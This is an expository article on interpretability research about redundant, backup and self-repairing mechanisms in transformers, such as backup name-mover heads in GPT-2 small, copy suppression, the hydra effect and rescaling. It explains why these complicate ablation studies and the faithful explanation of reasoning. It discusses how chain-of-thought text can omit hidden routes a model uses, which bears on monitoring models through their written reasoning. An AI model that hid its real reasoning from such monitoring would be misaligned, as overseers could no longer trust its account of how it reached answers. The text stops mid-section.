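# Redundant, parallel and self-repairing mechanisms in language models as a problem for explaining their reasoning

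## Transformers, written reasoning and what a faithful explanation is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most current models can write out some working before they answer, and people often read that working as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have found that a model can often reach the same answer by several internal routes. Some routes run side by side, and others become active only when an experimenter disables the usual one. Both make the model's reasoning harder to explain, because removing the part responsible for an answer may leave the answer unchanged, and the written working may describe one real route but omit another that would have been enough on its own.

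*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model with room to write will typically use Pythagoras's theorem, writing that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. This reasoning text before the final answer is the model's chain of thought (CoT). But the 5-12-13 triangle is common in school textbooks, so the model may well have learned to recall the 13, or even the 30, from training. The arithmetic is also simple enough that the model could do it in its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) without writing it out. All three routes give 30 cm, and if the model used two or three of them in the same run, it is unclear which one the text should describe.

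The silent routes are plausible. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition maths problems right when it had to answer at once, with no written reasoning. With meaningless filler before the answer, such as a run of counting numbers, it got 51%. The filler contains no reasoning, so the extra six points presumably come from extra hidden computation. The AI safety group Redwood Research estimates in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. That task length has doubled roughly every year, and GPT-5.5 already has stronger successors. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models also frequently use memorised facts, rules of thumb and proper algorithms as simultaneous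 routes.

### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. The layers do not overwrite it. Each one computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so what arrives at the top is a sum:

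final vector = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and each bracket holds what one layer's attention heads (a) and MLP (m) contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and is the only route through which layers exchange information. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so two pathways can easily coexist because neither has to displace the other to reach the output.

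Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at the last token can read from the vector at "12" and add part of its content to the last token's own vector. The heads in one layer run in parallel, independently of each other, and their outputs are added together. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of units called neurons) works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. MLP layers also retrieve much of the factual information, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all called components. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. The same survey describes a weakness of such proposals, which is that an analysis can find a computation that contributes to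 a behaviour without establishing whether it is sufficient or is one of several that produce the behaviour together.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum if we hold fixed a rescaling step just before the end. So if the logit of "30" is 5, we can say that one head contributed 3, a later head 0.5, and everything else 1.5.

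The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. This loop allows a chain of thought to help produce the answer, not just comment on it. Information within the network only travels upward, so layer 10 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 40, either at that position or at any later one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model can only get the result back to the lower layers by writing it down. Once "169" is in the text, every layer can use it. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a tendency to reason in writing when the task does not require it. A current model almost certainly does not need to write out the steps for the triangle problem. If it does write them, they may have led to the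 answer, but nobody can tell by reading them whether they did.

### Removing a part, or swapping it

The usual way to find out is to interfere with the network and watch the answer. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with a value that carries little or no information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common choices, writing A(x) for the output of component A on input x. Suppose A is the head that supplies 3 of the 5 points behind "30". Suppose also that it supplies 1 point on average over a collection of geometry questions, and −0.5 on one particular other question. If nothing else in the network reacts, the choices give these results:

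| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | A now supplies | Logit of "30" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A(x) | 3 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | average of A over many inputs | 1 | 3 |
| Resample | A(x′), for another input x′ | −0.5 | 1.5 |

So the same head looks more or less important depending on the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. An ablation deletes information that later components needed, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The network then treats the input as a different one or meets a combination it never met in training. To minimize spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers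 use heavily, with a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of that of mean ablation and 18% of that of resample ablation. Most of the damage the standard methods measured there was therefore spoofing, which makes a drop in performance weaker evidence about a component's job than it looks.

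Activation patching is a more controlled relative of ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved Louvre version. The effect is

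patching effect = y(x, with A set to A(x′)) − y(x)

where y is usually the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If y is +4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and +1 after the patch, the effect is −3 out of a possible −8. The two prompts share their grammar and their topic, so the −3 concerns the landmark and little else.

Patching works in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run and tests whether the component is necessary in that run. Denoising puts a normal activation into the altered run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and redundancy is one of the cases where their results differ.

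All of this has so far assumed that the rest of the network sits still, but later components read from the residual stream and may respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two standard quantities from causal inference to keep track of this:

direct effect = y(A ablated, later components held at their original outputs) − y(intact)

total effect = y(A ablated, later components free to respond) − y(intact)

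With the numbers above and zero ablation, the direct effect of the head on the logit of "30" is 2 − 5 = −3. If the later layers then run on the changed stream, and the later head supplies 2.5 instead of 0.5, the logit is 0 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and the total effect is only −1. The 2-point difference between the two effects is due to self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the damage. McGrath and colleagues remark that one would naturally expect the opposite, since breaking a component should also break whatever depends on it.

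### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached that answer. In their paper on chains of thought, Barez and colleagues say that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, but need not describe every internal calculation.

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate the two, and illustrates the danger with an invented system that "explains" each answer by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions,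 even though every explanation is false. Similarly, correct geometry doesn't show that the written steps about the triangle are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", and then ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found that many of the tests in use at the time relied on an unstated premise, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They call this the Model Assumption and state it without defending it. The triangle example counts against it, because one model could recall the 30 and another calculate it, with identical outputs. A single model that does both is even harder to explain, because "the reasoning process" then doesn't refer to one process. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend grading faithfulness on a scale, since they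 expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful. That seems right, but grading the text still requires a process to compare it with.

### Four arrangements of two pathways

Four ways of combining two pathways, A and B, are enough to classify the known cases, from backup heads to arithmetic and factual recall. In the first three rows below, 1 means the model gives the right answer and 0 means it does not. The last row gives the logit of the right answer, to which A contributes 3 and B contributes 2.

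| Arrangement | Rule | A and B | B only | A only | Neither | B's role while A works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | also delivers the answer |
| Backup | B acts only if A fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Complementary | A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | supplies a needed part |
| Additive | A + B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | adds its 2 |

In the triangle example, recall and hidden calculation would be redundant if both produced 30 every time. Calculation would be a backup if it started only when recall failed. A pathway that finds the hypotenuse and one that adds the legs would be complementary.

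The redundant and backup rows have identical outcomes, so removing pathways and checking the answer cannot distinguish them. The experimenter has to look at what B does in the undisturbed run. McGrath and colleagues give a minimal model of a backup in which the output is A + B, A normally delivers a value u, and B delivers 0 if A has done so and u otherwise. With u = 5, the intact output is 5 + 0. If A is ablated, the output is 0 + 5. Ablating A therefore has a direct effect of −5 and a total effect of zero, even though A supplied the whole output in the intact run.

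Patching in both directions gives more information. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call the "and" case, the pathways are complementary, so noising either one breaks the answer, while denoising only one restores nothing. In the "or" case, the pathways are redundant, so denoising either one restores the answer, while noising only one has no effect. They suggest treating backup heads as a leaky kind of "or". Ideally, though, denoising should distinguish a backup from a redundant pathway, because the backup, B, was inactive in the normal run, and copying that inactive state into the altered run repairs nothing.

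Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the two directions to sort the connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which match the complementary, redundant and additive rows. They have no separate gate for backups. Connections found only by noising were classed as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They then removed one or two connections at a time and measured how far the model's output shifted. Removing two connections shifted it about as much as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection from an OR gate did little, but this was nearly guaranteed because noising had already missed those connections. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to recover complementary pathways in full and redundant ones in part or not at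 all.

The row a pair belongs to can also depend on what the experimenter records. In the additive pair, the pathways add 3 and 2 to the right answer's logit. If the best wrong answer has a logit of 1, either pathway alone keeps the right answer on top, so an experimenter who records only the final answer will class the two as redundant. If the best wrong answer has a logit of 4, the right answer comes out on top only when both pathways are active, so the same experimenter will class them as complementary.

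## Backup attention heads

The best-studied backup in a language model is in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it while checking their explanation, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, of how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A three-step rule is enough to find it: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

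### How the model finds the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the model's output with a method they call path patching. This form of activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, here one with three unrelated names, and passes the change only to chosen later components. If the other heads' outputs are held fixed, the result is close to the head's direct effect on the logits.

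The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which the information flows, the main ones are:

1. **Duplicate-token heads** work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, which look for the word that followed an earlier occurrence, supply the same signal by a different mechanism, so the circuit has some redundancy even at this stage.
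2. **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) work at the last word, "to". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name.
3. **Name movers** also work at "to". There are three, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero). Because of the S-inhibition signal they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.
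4. **Negative name movers**, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" too, but lower her logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's bets, since a confident mistake costs a lot in training.

The S-inhibition signal has two parts, the repeated name and its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues reversed each part separately and found that the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where "position" and "name" are each 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. The two parts therefore act as approximately additive pathways within a single class of heads.

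### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues replaced the three name movers' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. If the name movers produce the answer, as this account holds, the model should have failed without them.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still disabled. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it. Wang and colleagues took the eight helpful heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, and named them backup name movers. They call the 2% cut-off arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and one attends more to the first "John". The eighth, 9.7, attends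 to the second "John", and the paper describes it as copying that name in one place and as writing negatively in another.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be backups in the strict sense. They are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and below the third. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so changes to the name movers can't affect what 9.0 and 9.7 write, though their output may matter more once the name movers are gone. The other six are in layers 10 and 11, so their output can change in response.

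*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ablated the same groups of heads on 256 pairs of names and again found that the backups look relatively unimportant while the name movers are working. Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one sufficient cause keeps another from operating.

### Testing whether the circuit is complete

After this surprise, Wang and colleagues asked what else their circuit might lack. As a basic check, they ablated every head outside the circuit C and compared its average logit difference, F(C), with that of the whole model, F(M). F(C) was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of it. They call a circuit faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, which is a much weaker requirement than correctly describing how the model reached its answer.

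A simpler circuit with no backup heads or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the circuit the researchers believed in. This showed that matching the full model's performance is a weak test of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that leaving out heads that hurt performance can offset leaving out heads that help, so an incomplete explanation can score as well as a complete one. They describe this as an unsolved problem.

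A stricter check came from an imagined model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough. C₁ alone matches this model perfectly. But if C₁ is then removed from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty, while the model still works through C₂. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this number should be small:

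incompleteness(K) = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Incompleteness was low for random sets and for whole classes of heads. They also searched greedily, adding at each step whichever of a few randomly drawn heads increased incompleteness most. This search found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One set combined two name movers with two induction heads and a head that copies information from the previous word. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret these mixtures.

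Adding the backups improved the circuit, since the simpler one failed even on random sets and whole classes of heads. But both circuits did about equally badly on the sets found by greedy search. So even with the backups included, the explanation did not predict how the model would behave once damaged.

### Copy suppression

Part of the repair happens without another head taking over. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the negative name mover head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses copying. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction in the residual stream, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this mechanism,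 what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities.

The same mechanism offsets damage in the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is a word already in the sentence, so the negative heads push her logit down. When the name movers are gone, there is less of a prediction to suppress, the negative heads ease off, and part of the lost logit comes back. McDougall and colleagues measured the share of the repair due to each later head c as

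share(c) = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where x is a head's contribution to the logit difference in the intact model, y is its contribution after the ablation, and the sum runs over all the later heads. A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 has supplied 1 point of repair, even though it still works against the right answer. The two negative heads together supplied 39%.

When the name movers write "Mary", negative heads attend more to that name and backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers reverses both responses, without requiring any mechanism for detecting damage. The negative heads then suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more, and either change raises the logit difference.

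It is still unclear how the name movers' output holds the backup heads back. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of that output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" from what the later heads read. The contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so the backups must depend on something else in the output. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than the "Mary" part. The copy-suppression account therefore describes the negative heads' behavior well but explains less completely what triggers it.

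Wang and colleagues initially suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McDougall and colleagues later found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for at least that part of the repair.

### Backup heads on other text

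*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) defines backup name movers as the heads that perform the name movers' function if the name movers are ablated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran GPT-2 small on more general text and observed the same heads moving names with nothing ablated. The word "backup" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that these heads have no job of their own.

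They also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, instead of the later version that the backup heads normally read. The backup heads began to move names. Rushing and Nanda think that both kinds of head respond to the same cue that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier, usually respond first and remove the cue. If so, the two kinds differ mainly in how early they come in the model.

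The label "backup" then describes a head's role in one task, so a model's backup heads would have to be listed separately for each task. A researcher who finds that a head has no effect on the name sentences has learned little about whether the model uses it for other tasks.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found their backups by disabling the name movers and looking again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method, called CoAx for short. The researcher supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures how much removing u matters while S is present and how much it matters once S is gone. With z for the model's full list of logits:

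effect(u) = z(intact) − z(u removed)

effect(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed)

score(u) = size of effect(u | S) − size of effect(u)

The size of a change v is its variance across tokens, Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over the prompts. Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change under those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count for more. Adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A backup head should get a high score, while heads that are always important or never important should score near zero.

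Gong and colleagues prove that comparing the two states is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a model adds to the logit of the right answer the amount

w × [q + (1 − q) × b]

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. A second component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant. The amounts added are then:

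| | Neither removed | b removed | n removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary set present | w | w | w |
| Primary set removed | w | 0 | w |

The backup b and the irrelevant component n can be distinguished in the second row but not in the first, where they have the same activation and removing or slightly nudging either changes nothing. Any score that uses only these three facts about each component in the intact model must therefore rank them equally.

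The method also captures interactions among more than two heads. For example, a head might matter only when two particular name movers are both missing. Gong and colleagues show that the difference effect(u | S) − effect(u) is exactly the sum of all the interactions between u and the members of S, in pairs, triples and larger groups. Researchers can get this sum from two ablations per head, without calculating each interaction separately.

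#### Results in GPT-2 small

On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. They set head outputs to zero and recorded how far it dropped:

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed one at a time | Drop when removed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group seems almost unnecessary when judged separately, but removing both does 1.9 times the damage expected from their individual effects. About half of the original logit difference still remains, so the eleven heads are not the only source of the right answer.

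In the intact model, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 points, the eight backups 0.57, and the remaining 133 heads −0.77. When the name movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11 points to 1.68, and that of the remaining heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose by 1.16 to 0.39. Roughly half of the compensation therefore came from outside the documented backups, which fits well with the share that McDougall and colleagues attribute to copy suppression. The backups' contribution in the intact model also shows that they are never fully dormant. They fall between a pure backup and an additive pathway, and their response grows gradually as more name movers are removed.

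To test the ranking, Gong and colleagues treated the eight documented backups as the right answers among 141 candidate heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance). CoAx reached 0.941, while the best standard attribution method on the intact model, which was gradient-based, reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, so comparing the model with and without the name movers improves the ranking a good deal. The top of the list is less impressive than the AUC suggests, because only four of the eight backups are in the first eight places and about six are in the first twenty.

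The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any large enough disturbance. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they did, how far they shifted the output, and their depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

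The heads that CoAx selects also do some of the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then froze the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Only half of the selected heads are on the documented list, so the list probably omits some heads that take part in the repair.

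Some methods that leave the model intact also scored well at finding backup heads. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the last word gave an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Both rankings rely on knowing what a name mover does or which heads the name movers are, and the second matched the documented backups poorly in a later removal test. Still, real backups do leave traces in the intact model. GPT-2 small's are easier to find than the perfectly dormant ones in the proof, which also considers only scores built from a short list of measurements.

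#### Other models and the choice of primary set

Nobody has documented backup heads in other models in the same detail, so Gong and colleagues used a looser test on eight other models from six families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The researchers removed its four strongest induction heads (the primary set) along with ten more heads chosen by CoAx, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four plus ten random heads. The CoAx choice did more damage in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest model to 22 times as much in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

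However, CoAx had no clear advantage there over simpler methods. On average across the model families, ablating the heads it selected did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating random heads. The figure was 6.9 for the gradient-based method, which had scored only 0.665 in GPT-2 small. In three of the eight models, picking the heads with the largest individual effects worked better than CoAx. The test shows that the selected heads matter for the task once the induction heads are gone, but not that they were dormant before.

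CoAx also requires the analyst to supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Wrong members are a bigger problem. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem. Wang and colleagues could solve it in the name task because the name movers write directly to the output, so path patching can find them. A primary component that works mainly through later components would be harder to find, because it would have no large direct effect and its backups could mask much of its total effect.

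## How later layers compensate for a removed part, and why

The backups in GPT-2 small were found on one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, when it was recalling facts. The model followed the design of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball".

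For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time and only at the last position. They used resample ablation and averaged over 15 replacements, because results from single replacements were noisy. They then compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with the total effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller, so ablating a layer that strongly raised the logit for "baseball" could still change that logit very little. The two effects were only weakly correlated, except late in the network.

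In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads in place of a severed one. They admit that the name is an exaggeration, because sometimes only one head becomes more important, and on average the increase doesn't make up for the whole loss.

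### Takeover and erasure

The MLP layers responded in a different way. Many of the late ones had been lowering the logit of the preferred token all along, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe both responses with one toy model:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is the output of a first component (normally equal to u), and f is the output of a second component that can respond to the first. Ablation sets x to 0. There are two simple choices of f for which the ablation leaves y unchanged. With u = 5 they give:

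| Case | f(x, u) | y in the intact model | y after ablating x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-repair | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Erasure | −x | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The self-repair case is the pure backup described earlier. In the erasure case, the second component was cancelling the first's output. Once the first is removed, the second has nothing left to cancel, and no component takes over the first's role.

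In practice, erasure is partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component directly lowers the logit by x, but the later component then stops subtracting 0.7x. The net drop is only 0.3x, so the model appears to recover 0.7x. They call this loss of erasure "anti-erasure".

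If another component takes over, the model has a second way of producing the answer, and a full explanation should mention it. If the answer survives because later layers no longer have the removed component's output to erase, there may be no second way, and the component contributed less to the final answer than its direct effect suggested.

To measure compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the later layers' direct effects after each ablation and compared the sum with the ablated layer's direct effect. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. The 92% shows that the response was very regular, not that it was nearly complete. If later layers always restored exactly half of the lost logit, the variance explained would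 be 100% and the restoration 50%. Past layer 13, the fitted restoration was below 100% at every layer.

The makeup of the response also changes with depth. Changes in attention layers account for much more of it after ablations early in the network. By layer 22 the MLP layers predict the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of it consists of MLP layers erasing less. Hardly any other heads take over where the compensation is most regular, so the image of a hydra growing new heads fits badly there.

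It is also unclear how much of a removed layer's function a later layer restores. An attention layer may supply intermediate information to later layers as well as raise the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that the compensating layer might restore only the logit or that information too, and that finding out would require ablating several layers at once.

### Single heads on ordinary text

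Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are an unusual kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. They tested GPT-2 models, several sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models) and Llama-7B. For each token, they measured self-repair as the total effect on the logit of the actual next token minus the direct effect on it.

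Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In every model they tested, many heads in the later layers were partly repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied widely. For the same head, it was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the original loss on others, where the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but didn't get them. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

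Partial repair does little to hide the most important heads in a circuit, because these few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when an ablation shows only a third of their effect. But a method may include or leave out heads of middling importance depending on how much repair each gets.

### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repair happens without any component changing its output. Before a transformer turns the final vector into logits, a step called LayerNorm (or the similar RMSNorm) divides the vector by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head changes the vector and therefore S, though interpretability researchers often treat S as a constant.

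Rushing and Nanda derive the consequence for a head in the last layer, with nothing after it that could respond. Write r for the final vector and L for the direction that the model uses to read off the right token's logit. Then

logit = (r · L) / S

If the ablation changes the head's output by h and the scale from S to S′,

new logit = ((r + h) · L) / S′ = (S/S′) × (r · L)/S + (S/S′) × (h · L)/S

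The term (r · L)/S is the old logit, and (h · L)/S is the change in the head's direct effect at the old scale. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, meaning the vector becomes about 2% shorter. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Because it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, more than half of the loss seems to have been repaired. This 2% rescaling has a large effect because it applies to the whole logit, which includes contributions from every component, while the head's own contribution is small.

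This repair helps the model less than the figure suggests, because rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. A rival token with a logit of 10 that the head doesn't affect gains 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. The right token's lead therefore shrinks from 5 to 4.59, so 0.41 of the original 0.5 is still lost. Rescaling also can't change which token comes first, since it multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

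The vector gets shorter because when a head pushes strongly toward the right token, other components usually do too, so the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, while its replacement usually doesn't. For one last-layer head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. That model runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only the rescaling comes after a last-layer head, and any repair must be due to the rescaling.

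Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. They treat this as a rough indication. On many tokens the repair was larger than the direct effect, so they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging, and they note that the 30% could partly reflect how often the upper limit applied. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although parts of the paper describe it as a share of the self-repair. Experimenters can prevent the rescaling by holding S fixed while they ablate.

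### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues had found to perform erasure. They ablated a late head and measured the change in every neuron of the final MLP layer. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair. On over 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, a single one of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

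Most of these top neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, an effect called anti-erasure. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, this happened even on tokens where the MLP layer as a whole was raising the logit.

The neurons involved differ from text to text. In that Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most active repairers on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher can't make one list of erasing neurons that holds for every text. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed a little, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron was typically an eraser.

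### Standing counterweights

If much of the compensation comes from later layers erasing less, "repair" may be the wrong word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to respond to damage are counterweights, which oppose a signal in proportion to its strength whether or not anyone has tampered with it. An ablation weakens the signal, so they oppose it less.

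They point out that an ordinary ablation can't separate this account from its rival. Deleting a component compares two states, and a part that switches on when the signal fails can look the same in both as a part that responds in proportion. So they varied the signal in steps. Their models judged factual statements true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite truth value. In versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core and set their activation to

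activation = m − (λ/2) × (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, and m is halfway between them. The dose λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 when it favors neither verdict, and −1 when it carries the partner's signal.

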